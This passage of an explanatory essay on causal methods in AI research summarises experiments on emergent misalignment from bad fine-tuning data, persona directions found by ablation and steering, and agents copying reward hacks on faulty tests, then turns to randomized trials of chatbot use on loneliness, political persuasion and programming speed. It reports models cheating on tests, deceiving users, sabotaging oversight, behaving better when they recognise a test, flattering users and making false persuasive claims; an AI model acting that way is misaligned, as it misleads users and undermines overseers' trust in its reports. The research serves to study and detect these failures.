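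Attempts to repeat the experiment on other models have had mixed results. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it covers, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They then compared copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code in 12 open-weight models. Only two models showed a significant difference in each of two training runs. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teaching-control copies gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time and the insecure-code copies 1.8 to 5.2%, the reverse of the original pattern. The causal claim is well supported for GPT-4o and some other large models, but it is not true of language models in general.

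Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect was stronger in larger models (r = 0.67 across 13 models). This finding is observational, even though it comes from an experiment, because they did not vary size on its own. The largest models also differ from the rest in their makers, training data and design. Their finding about when the effect appears is better supported, because they varied the amount of training themselves. Where insecure code did cause misalignment, stopping training early prevented it and kept 93% of the coding skill on average.

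A control data set can also differ from the main one in unintended ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Only 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the resulting misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao's team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Wang and colleagues had reported a similar recovery in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao's result is a good reason to check such data for differences in length as well as content.

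### Ablation and its opposite

Controlled fine-tuning can show that insecure code changed a model, but not what changed inside it. To find out, researchers intervene on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute for each piece of text. We can treat one of these lists as a vector *h*. Some property of the text, such as a sarcastic tone, may correspond to a direction *v*, which is a vector of length 1. To ablate the direction, researchers subtract the part of *h* that lies along it:

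h′ = h − (h · v)v

To add the direction, they move *h* some distance α along it:

h′ = h + αv

In Nadaf's model, *h* has 5,120 numbers. Suppose instead that it has only two, (3, 4), and that *v* is (1, 0). Ablation gives (0, 4), and adding the direction with α = 2 gives (5, 4).

Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues that found a direction for misalignment in a model's activations. Soligo's team computed it by subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from the average for misaligned answers. When they added this direction to an ordinary model's activations, the model became misaligned. When they removed it from the activations of models that had become misaligned through several kinds of training, those models became more aligned.

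Wang and colleagues searched more widely, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on bad data. This step was observational, since a feature may become more active without causing misalignment. They then added or subtracted the selected features and kept the ten with the strongest effects. The strongest of these, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned copies of the model suppressed such answers.

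Researchers can test whether a direction is necessary for misalignment by removing it from a model. If the misalignment disappears, but remains when they remove a random direction instead, then it depended on the original direction in that model. If removing the direction does not eliminate the misalignment, the result is less informative, because the model may have another route to the same behavior. Researchers can also test whether the direction is sufficient by adding it to an ordinary model. If the model becomes misaligned, the direction can cause misalignment without any insecure code, though fine-tuning may still cause it in a different way.

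Nadaf carried out both tests. The Qwen model was given the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences and fixed the set before any of the study's misaligned models existed, so their behavior could not influence the choice.

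After fine-tuning on bad data without any intervention, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model at increasing strengths gave rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while adding a random vector had no effect. But when Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only about a third. This suggests that, in this model, the directions were necessary for misalignment to develop but much less necessary for it to persist.

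Ablating a feature sets the component along *v* to zero, but subtracting it, as Wang and colleagues did, can push the component below zero. The difference may matter a good deal during training. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

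The main objection to ablation is that it may work by damaging the model. However, the average coherence score of Nadaf's model rose from 85.9 to 96.3. The directions also overlapped with one that represents the model's role as an assistant, so Nadaf repeated the removal without the overlapping part and again got 0.0%. These checks make general damage unlikely. But the ablation may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, because the model also stopped learning the narrow bad behavior in its training data. Its score for that behavior fell from 0.902 to 0.000, far more than the 5 points out of 100 that Nadaf had set as the maximum acceptable loss. Nadaf points out that this score partly measures the same thing as the misalignment score, so the two would tend to fall together. Nadaf did not run the experiment that would settle the matter. A stricter control would also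 remove random directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions.

### Randomized prompts

Many claims about models concern how they respond to a particular kind of input, which researchers can test by varying the text without changing the model. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, tested whether a patient's social background changes a model's medical advice. They had one model write 500 emergency-room cases, each with a complaint, a history, examination findings and vital signs. Two physicians reviewed 200 of the cases, and fewer than 5% needed corrections.

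The researchers then made 24 versions of every case. One did not mention the patient's background, and the other 23 each added a label, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". Nine other models answered four questions about each version: how urgent the case was, what further tests the patient needed, whether to admit the patient, and whether to arrange a mental health assessment. That makes 500 × 24 × 9 × 4 = 432,000 answers. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes the team's larger study, published in 2025, with 1,000 cases, 32 backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers.

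The design is slightly better than randomization because every case appears with every label, so the medical facts are the same in all the groups. If the researchers had drawn one label at random for each case, the unhoused patients might by chance have had more serious complaints. The design is possible only because a model can process the same case 24 times without retaining anything from earlier runs.

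The largest effects were on mental health assessments. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend one when the label was "unhoused" than when there was no label. Effects on urgency were far smaller and were significant in only two of the nine models, one of which rated unhoused patients 3.0% more urgent. High-income patients got more recommendations for advanced scans, 7.4% more in one Qwen model. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) later studied the same question using simulated gastroenterology cases in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*.

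Since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the effect of a label on one case is a difference between two probabilities. Let p₁(x) be the probability that the model recommends an assessment for case *x* with the label, and p₀(x) the probability without it. If P(x) is the share of cases that are of type *x*, the average effect is:

average effect = Σ P(x) × [p₁(x) − p₀(x)]

In an invented example, there are three types of case.

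| Type of case | Without the label | With the label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle injury | 5% | 35% | +30 points |
| Chest pain | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| Panic attack | 90% | 85% | −5 points |

The label's average effect depends on the mix of cases, even when the model stays the same. In a test with equal numbers of each type of case, the average is about 11.7 points. In an emergency room where 60% of patients have ankle injuries, 30% have chest pain and 10% have panic attacks, it is 20.5 points. In a psychiatric clinic where 10% have ankle injuries, 10% have chest pain and 80% have panic attacks, it is zero, even though the label still affects every type of case.

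Unrepresentative prompts are a problem even for a perfectly controlled experiment. Omar and colleagues addressed this by matching the complaints and ages in their cases to statistics on actual emergency visits. They could match only the features they measured, though, and a tidy summary may still differ from the notes a doctor types in a hurry. According to Mount Sinai, the team plans to simulate longer clinical conversations and test models in hospitals. For emergent misalignment, the usual remedy is to ask more questions. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 prompts instead of eight. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, and found that two models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could be misaligned in very different ways.

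A label may also justify a different recommendation. For example, a doctor may have good reasons to plan a different discharge for a patient who has nowhere to sleep. The experiment shows that the label changed the recommendation, but deciding whether the change was an error requires comparing the recommendation with a clinical standard. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences in the larger study did not match what doctors would recommend, and that changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

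### The unit of replication

Because a model can answer a thousand questions in a few minutes, it is easy to overestimate how much evidence an experiment provides. Suppose researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on insecure code and collect 1,000 answers from it. They learn a lot about that copy, but they have tested the claim that insecure code causes misalignment only once, because they applied the insecure code only once. Similarly, a doctor who gives a drug to one patient and takes 1,000 blood pressure readings has still tested the drug on only one patient.

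Training depends partly on chance, for example on the order in which the model meets the examples. A number called the seed controls these random choices, so a second run with another seed may turn out differently. If researchers train *R* copies and collect *n* answers from each, the uncertainty in their estimate has two parts:

variance of the estimate = (variance between runs) / R + (variance between answers within a run) / (R × n)

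Collecting more answers from each run reduces the error from variation between answers, but not the error from variation between runs. In an invented example, the misalignment rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and single answers within a run vary with a standard deviation of 40 points. One run with 1,000 answers gives a standard error of about 10 points, while ten runs with 100 answers each give about 3.4 points. Treating the 1,000 answers from the single run as independent would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is far too small.

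Whether a study with only one training run finds a significant effect can depend on the random seed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained insecure-code and secure-code copies of Llama-3.1-70B with two seeds and collected 720 answers from each copy. On their 10-point alignment scale, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 points with the other, which was highly significant.

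Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each combination of model and data set, and gave each control copy the same seed as its partner. They argue that randomness in training therefore cannot explain the difference between the two. This claim is too strong, because although a shared seed makes the comparison fairer, nobody can tell from one pair of copies whether another seed would have produced the same gap. Their study is more convincing about general patterns, because they repeated the experiment across eight models and 13 data sets.

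Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so 50 answers to one question provide less evidence than one answer to each of 50 questions. Nadaf therefore treats the question as the unit of analysis. For the main ablation result, Nadaf used three seeds.

How much replication a study needs depends on its claim. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular model treats unhoused patients differently needs a large and varied sample of cases. It doesn't need anyone to train the model again, because its claim is only about that model. A claim about what a type of training does to models needs several training runs, and preferably several models.

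### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some claims are about groups of AI systems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents, which are models that use tools and work with little supervision, pick up cheating from each other. The subject of the study is therefore interference between units, which is a nuisance in most trials. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and recorded the plans and predictions in advance. An agent here means one session of a model, and in experiments with several rounds, each round counts separately.

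Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing a program that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Among agents whose record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work. But live teammates produced these records, so Vaid did not control what each agent saw. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its teammates more likely to cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record showed. For the same model, OpenAI's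 gpt-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. This effect is still very large, though smaller than the first comparison suggests.

Other experiments tested the parts of this exposure separately. With no teammate's work in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when one sentence in the team instructions said that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Vaid also showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Approval therefore encourages copying but cannot fully explain it. Vaid suggests that the record also gives a working method to agents who have just seen every honest solution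 fail.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Vaid varied two features of each network: whether an agent's neighbors were also linked to each other, and whether the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and reached 12% when they posted warnings.

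The unit of analysis for these two features is the network, so the experiment has 12 units rather than several thousand. Vaid acknowledges that the experiment could not reliably detect the effect of the links, where the rates were 34% and 26%. Vaid reports that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is partly observational, because after the first round the agents' own behavior determined who had a cheating neighbor. No agent cheated on a second problem, which accounted for a third of the agents in this experiment. The networks show that cheating can spread from a single agent, but two problems are too few to estimate how often it would.

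Even so, researchers can test this claim about a whole group with a randomized experiment, which they can rarely do with groups of people. Vaid could build a dozen organizations, plant a cheater in each and compare what happened.

### How far the results carry

Much of the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from training data that no company would use on purpose, including deliberately bad advice, most of it generated by language models. Wang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human mistakes, including vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong answers to mathematics questions. As long as the model stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. This suggests that ordinary human errors in training data are much less dangerous than deliberately bad data.

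They reply that artificial data can still resemble some real threats. An attacker could deliberately poison part of a training set, and mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. They also tested models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which is a more realistic accident. The effect was narrower than with the artificial data. These models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they deceived users more and were more likely to sabotage human oversight.

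A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in actual use. Medical cases that differ only in the patient's race resemble a test for bias. In Vaid's study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The experiment cannot show whether the model behaves this way everywhere or recognized problems from an established benchmark.

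A model's recognizing a test doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison, since both groups take the same test. It does if the exposure itself reveals the test, as a demographic label might, or if good behavior in both groups hides a difference that would appear outside the laboratory. The teaching-version copies looked safe until a prompt mentioned a cybersecurity class, which shows how much can depend on a cue. Nadaf likewise found that a trigger phrase could bring back misalignment that an edit had supposedly removed from a model.

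Researchers can make their tests more like actual use, for instance by taking prompts from real conversations. They can also study how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by adding or removing signs of a test at random. Asking the model whether it noticed the test is less reliable. Vaid cites studies showing that a model's written reasoning may leave out the causes of its behavior, and therefore gives more weight to the experiments with labels than to what the agents wrote.

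Results may also hold for only one version of a model. Omar and colleagues ran their tests in September 2024, on models that have long since had successors. Differences between current models can be just as large. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat raised cheating to 96% in one OpenAI model and 58% in another, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Even the ranking may change with the setting, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Researchers can address this by repeating the same test on new models, which is easier when they share their materials, as Domingues and colleagues have done with their code. They can have some confidence that a mechanism found in many models will appear in the next one, but not that a percentage measured in one model will.

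### What only observation can show

The formula for the average effect combines the effect of a label on each type of case with how common each type is. Researchers can measure the effects in a laboratory, but to know how common each type is, they need records of what people actually ask, such as the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated. Any claim about how often a behavior occurs in real use needs such records too. A 20% rate of misaligned answers on eight selected questions gives almost no information about how many of GPT-4o's users would ever see one.

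How often the exposure occurs is also an observational question. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and leaves to future research how often first cheats occur among agents working in actual organizations. An experiment with insecure code can't show how many companies fine-tune models on data bad enough to matter, so someone would have to inspect the data sets. Whether a biased recommendation harms a patient depends on what the doctor does with it, and finding that out requires a study of people.

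## Randomized trials with people who use AI

Researchers cannot copy a person or return them to an earlier state, so trials with people compare either groups of people or tasks done by the same person. What researchers randomize determines which question they can answer.

Some trials randomize access to AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one group of ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and another for a single day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, let programmers use AI on some tasks but not on others (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

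Other trials give nearly everyone a chatbot and vary its behavior. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its user. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied how a chatbot argued about politics. Researchers can also randomize the instructions they give participants. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) told some people to discuss personal matters with a chatbot and others to discuss impersonal ones.

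| Trial | What the researchers randomized | Participants | Length | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and the type of conversation | 981 adults | Four weeks | Loneliness, socializing, dependence on the chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | The chatbot's friendliness, its memory and the topic | 2,028 UK adults | Four weeks | Attachment, emotional and social health |
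| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 625 US users of ChatGPT | Two weeks, with a follow-up two weeks later | Loneliness, well-being, social contact |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Whether a chatbot tried to persuade, and how | 76,977 UK adults | A conversation of about nine minutes | Agreement with political statements |
| Becker and colleagues | Permission to use AI on each task | 16 programmers doing 246 tasks | About two hours per task | Time to finish |

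### Loneliness and attachment

Everyone in Fang's trial used a chatbot for at least five minutes a day, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier, only whether some kinds of chatbot or conversation do so more than others. The differences between the randomized groups were small. Voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence.

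The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Although it comes from an experiment, this finding is observational, because participants chose how long to talk beyond five minutes, and lonely people may have chosen to talk longer.

The same problem also affects the finding that the advantages of voice faded among heavy users. If a pleasant voice keeps some lonely people talking who would have lost interest in text, the heavy users of voice will be lonelier to begin with than the heavy users of text, and comparing the two groups reintroduces confounding. To keep the benefit of randomization, researchers have to compare everyone they assigned to voice with everyone they assigned to text, regardless of how much each person used the AI. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis.

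Kirk and colleagues randomized the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behavior, such as humor, claims of feelings and interest in the user. They found a direction in the activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponded to this behavior, and added it in five amounts, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). Researchers use a similar method to steer models toward misalignment. Participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

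Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones raised sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Attachment peaked at a setting of +0.5, and the median model released in 2025 corresponded to about +0.28. But the warmer versions had no visible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over a month, though a few people could still have been seriously harmed.

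Talking about emotional matters left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than talking about politics did (−0.06 standard deviations, −0.11 to −0.01). To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or only lacked a benefit that the political ones had, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had talked to the chatbot only once. People who talked about politics daily were doing better than these people, and those who talked about emotional matters daily were doing about the same, which suggests a missing benefit. However, nobody randomized people between the two trials, so this comparison is observational too.

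Zhao and colleagues tested in mid-2026 what happens when people stop using AI. The participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical questions. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for this reduction. An effect of this size would move a typical participant from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but there was no significant change in emotional state or in time spent working. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

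The likely explanation is that people ask a chatbot for things they would otherwise ask a colleague or a relative. In the two-week group, 7.7% of written answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would have sought from AI. More satisfying social contact in the first week was also associated with less loneliness at the end. But Zhao and colleagues randomized abstention and not social contact, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

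The effect is also uncertain because 26% of the one-day group did not complete the survey at two weeks, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The whole effect would disappear if the one-day group's dropouts had become about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, assuming the two-week group's dropouts were not unusual. That is possible but not very likely, and an analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more connected.

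Other experiments appear to contradict this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews studies in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did. In another study, however, texting daily with a chatbot helped less than texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. The results are compatible if chatbots relieve loneliness more than solitary activities do, but less than the human company they sometimes replace.

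A chatbot's manner may affect how much it replaces human contact. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. By the end of a three-week study, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

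### Political beliefs

A short trial can change people's beliefs more easily than their loneliness. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale, talked to a model that tried to move them toward a chosen position, and rated the statements again. The effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

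When told simply to be as persuasive as possible, the models shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points (1.8 to 2.8), more than any other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6), which is evidence against the common fear that AI persuasion will depend mainly on tailoring arguments to each person.

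Conversation increased persuasion more than tailoring did. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, which implies effects of about 10 and 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. That would be about 4 points, which is a lot for one conversation that usually lasted under ten minutes.

Here, too, randomization supports some results better than others. Models were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional factual claim they made. But Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone or structure. They also assigned people to models at random, but could not randomize the size of models that companies had already built. Among open models that they had trained for conversation in the same way, a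 tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.8 points more persuasion (1.4 to 2.3). Among models whose final training companies had done in their own ways, it was associated with only 0.3 points more (−1.2 to 1.9). The claim about size rests on a comparison of 17 models, and having thousands of participants does not make that sample larger.

Some of the factual claims were false. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which suggests that a model told to produce evidence will produce some that is wrong. The trial is therefore good evidence that current chatbots can change political opinions, sometimes with false information. It is weaker evidence of how often they do so, because the participants were paid to take part, and many people outside a study would close the chat.

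### Programming speed

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, 16 experienced programmers listed tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. Only then did the researchers randomize each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". They defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that a negative number is a speed-up. Before starting, the programmers predicted an S of −24%. Afterwards they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, with an interval of +2% to +39%. A two-hour task would take about 2 hours 23 minutes.

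The gap between the last two estimates is a reason to run trials, because these programmers did not notice that AI was slowing them down. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted speed-ups of nearly 40%. Each programmer worked both with and without access to AI, so differences in skill between programmers cannot explain the result. But 16 people is a small sample to generalize from, and the programmers knew their projects so well that AI had less to offer them.

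Becker and colleagues also fixed the tasks before randomizing, which avoided a problem in other trials. Those trials measured output by lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can increase both without anyone getting more done. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a much larger trial, with 4,867 developers at several companies, that found an average productivity gain of 26%. Junior developers got most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. The results of the two trials are therefore more consistent than their headline numbers.

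In August 2025 the team started a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI (the interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new ones were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

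In an invented example, a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, an average of 26%. If the programmer keeps 30 of those 40 out of the trial, the average for the remaining 70 tasks is about 16%. The randomization is still fair and 16% is correct for those 70 tasks, but it understates how much time AI would save across all 100.

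Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more serious problem because it happened after randomization. The finished tasks in the two groups may no longer be comparable, so the estimate may be wrong even for the tasks in the trial.

The reluctance therefore probably did make the estimates of the speed-up too low, as METR believes. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that programmers know which tasks AI would speed up most, since the first trial showed how badly they can misjudge this. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have driven people away, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The size of the bias is unknown, but *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall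 speed-up of 6% and gets about 20% with deliberately high assumptions about the missing tasks and people.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept a period without AI, and fixed tasks would prevent programmers from choosing what to submit. Randomizing programmers instead of tasks would also stop them from withholding particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join if they could be assigned to do every task without AI.

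### How trials go wrong

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, based on five principles. Four of the principles come from a standard framework in the social sciences, and the fifth comes from the open-science movement.

| Principle | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the measured outcome match the one in the claim? | Lines of code stand in for productivity |
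| Internal validity | Did the assigned exposure cause the difference? | The control group uses AI anyway |
| External validity | Which people, tasks and systems does the result apply to? | Only people willing to give up AI take part |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Is the numerical evidence strong enough? | The sample is too small for the effect |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can other people check and repeat the study? | Nobody records which version of the model people used |

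A control group that uses AI anyway is contaminated. If the assignment affects people only by changing whether they use AI, and the effect of use is the same for everyone, then

observed difference = effect of use × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI)

Suppose AI use raises a loneliness score by 4 points, 90% of the group assigned to use AI do so, and 40% of the control group use it on their own phones. The trial will then show a difference of only 2 points. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants, so the researchers may well conclude that there is no effect.

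In an abstention trial, the same problem affects the group assigned to abstain. Among those who finished the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of the two-week group fully complied. If the others gained nothing, the effect of abstaining would be about 0.12 standard deviations instead of 0.10. The researchers could see ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but they relied on self-reports for other assistants used on phones. Contamination is also hard to define when ordinary products contain AI. Becker and colleagues allowed search engines in both conditions, although some search engines use AI in the background.

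Model updates can change the exposure in the middle of a trial. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, released under the same name in August 2024 and March 2025, and the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. For comparison, they estimate that a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the leading models would gain only about 3.2 points. A trial that spanned an update like GPT-4o's would average the effects of two different versions, so its result wouldn't measure the effect of either. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by running their own copy of an open model, but it was much smaller than the leading systems.

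Short tasks can exaggerate an effect or miss it. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions of Kirk's chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder versions, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. An effect on people's interest in future AI companionship appeared after a month of conversations but not after a single one.

Proxy outcomes stand in for what researchers want to know. Sadness at the end of a week's conversations is a proxy for dependence, and a questionnaire score is a proxy for illness. Kirk and colleagues added a behavioral measure by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, which 44% did. This measure does not depend on people's ability to describe their own feelings, but it may partly reflect politeness.

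People who volunteer for trials differ from other users, and the difference grows as people come to rely on AI. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 participants, all of whom were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Their sample therefore excludes people who would have demanded $500, just as METR's second trial lacks the most enthusiastic programmers. Kirk and colleagues matched their participants to the UK census by age, gender and race, but their sample still includes only people who join online studies.

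The guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. By that standard, the loneliness result of Zhao and colleagues is suggestive and needs to be replicated. They planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found. When a trial is too small to detect the true effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

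The guidelines also give a template for stating a result, which includes the population, exposure, comparison, period and effect size. In this form, the finding of Becker and colleagues is that allowing 16 experienced programmers to use early-2025 AI tools for tasks on their own projects increased the time they took by 19% (2% to 39%), compared with not allowing it. "AI slows programmers down" omits nearly all of these details, many of which have since changed.

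### Harms that researchers cannot randomize

No ethics committee would approve a trial that assigned people to use a chatbot expected to make them psychotic or suicidal. A trial is acceptable only if its likely harms are small and reversible, or if participants can expect a benefit that outweighs them. This limit applies even when participants consent, and people in the early stages of psychosis may be unable to consent.

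Kirk and colleagues stayed within the limit by studying the general population, keeping conversations short and watching for signs of distress. Participants could press a button to end a session and alert the researchers, and they used it only for technical problems. But these safeguards also narrow what the trial can show, because the people most likely to come to harm are those who talk to a chatbot all night, unsupervised. A reassuring average from supervised ten-minute sessions is weak evidence about them.

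Rare harms would be hard to study even without the ethical objection. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode in a given month and that a chatbot doubles the risk. A month-long trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, and nobody could supervise that many people closely enough to protect them.

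Researchers can instead randomize a change that they expect to help. A company could keep its current chatbot for half of a group of existing users and give the other half a version that flatters less or ends very long sessions. Nobody would face more danger than before. If delusional beliefs became less common with the new version, the change would have prevented some of them. Hill had this kind of result in mind when he asked whether a preventive action works. Such a trial is fair only while there is real doubt about the benefit. It estimates the effect of the change, not the product's total harm, because harms common to both versions cancel out.

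An AI version that looks safer may also cause harm. At the end of Kirk's trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Researchers therefore have to test safeguards for harm as well as benefit.

Trials can also reduce people's use of AI, as the one by Zhao and colleagues did. These trials study established users, whom a trial that introduces people to AI would miss, and they will become more important as people who have never used AI become harder to find. But ending an exposure may not undo its effects, as with Hill's nickel workers, and a habit of asking friends for help may not return in two weeks. Losing a chatbot may also distress someone who relies on it for comfort, so a trial of withdrawal needs supervision too.

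Researchers can include vulnerable people when the chatbot is a plausible treatment. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that clinicians helped to develop using simulated therapy sessions. The trial enrolled 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, and gave 106 of them access with daily reminders for four weeks. Such a trial can reveal side effects in the people most at risk, but only the side effects of a chatbot designed for patients. The patients in medical records who became ill while using an ordinary chatbot had a different exposure that no trial could ethically repeat.

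## Observational evidence on jobs, beliefs and mental health

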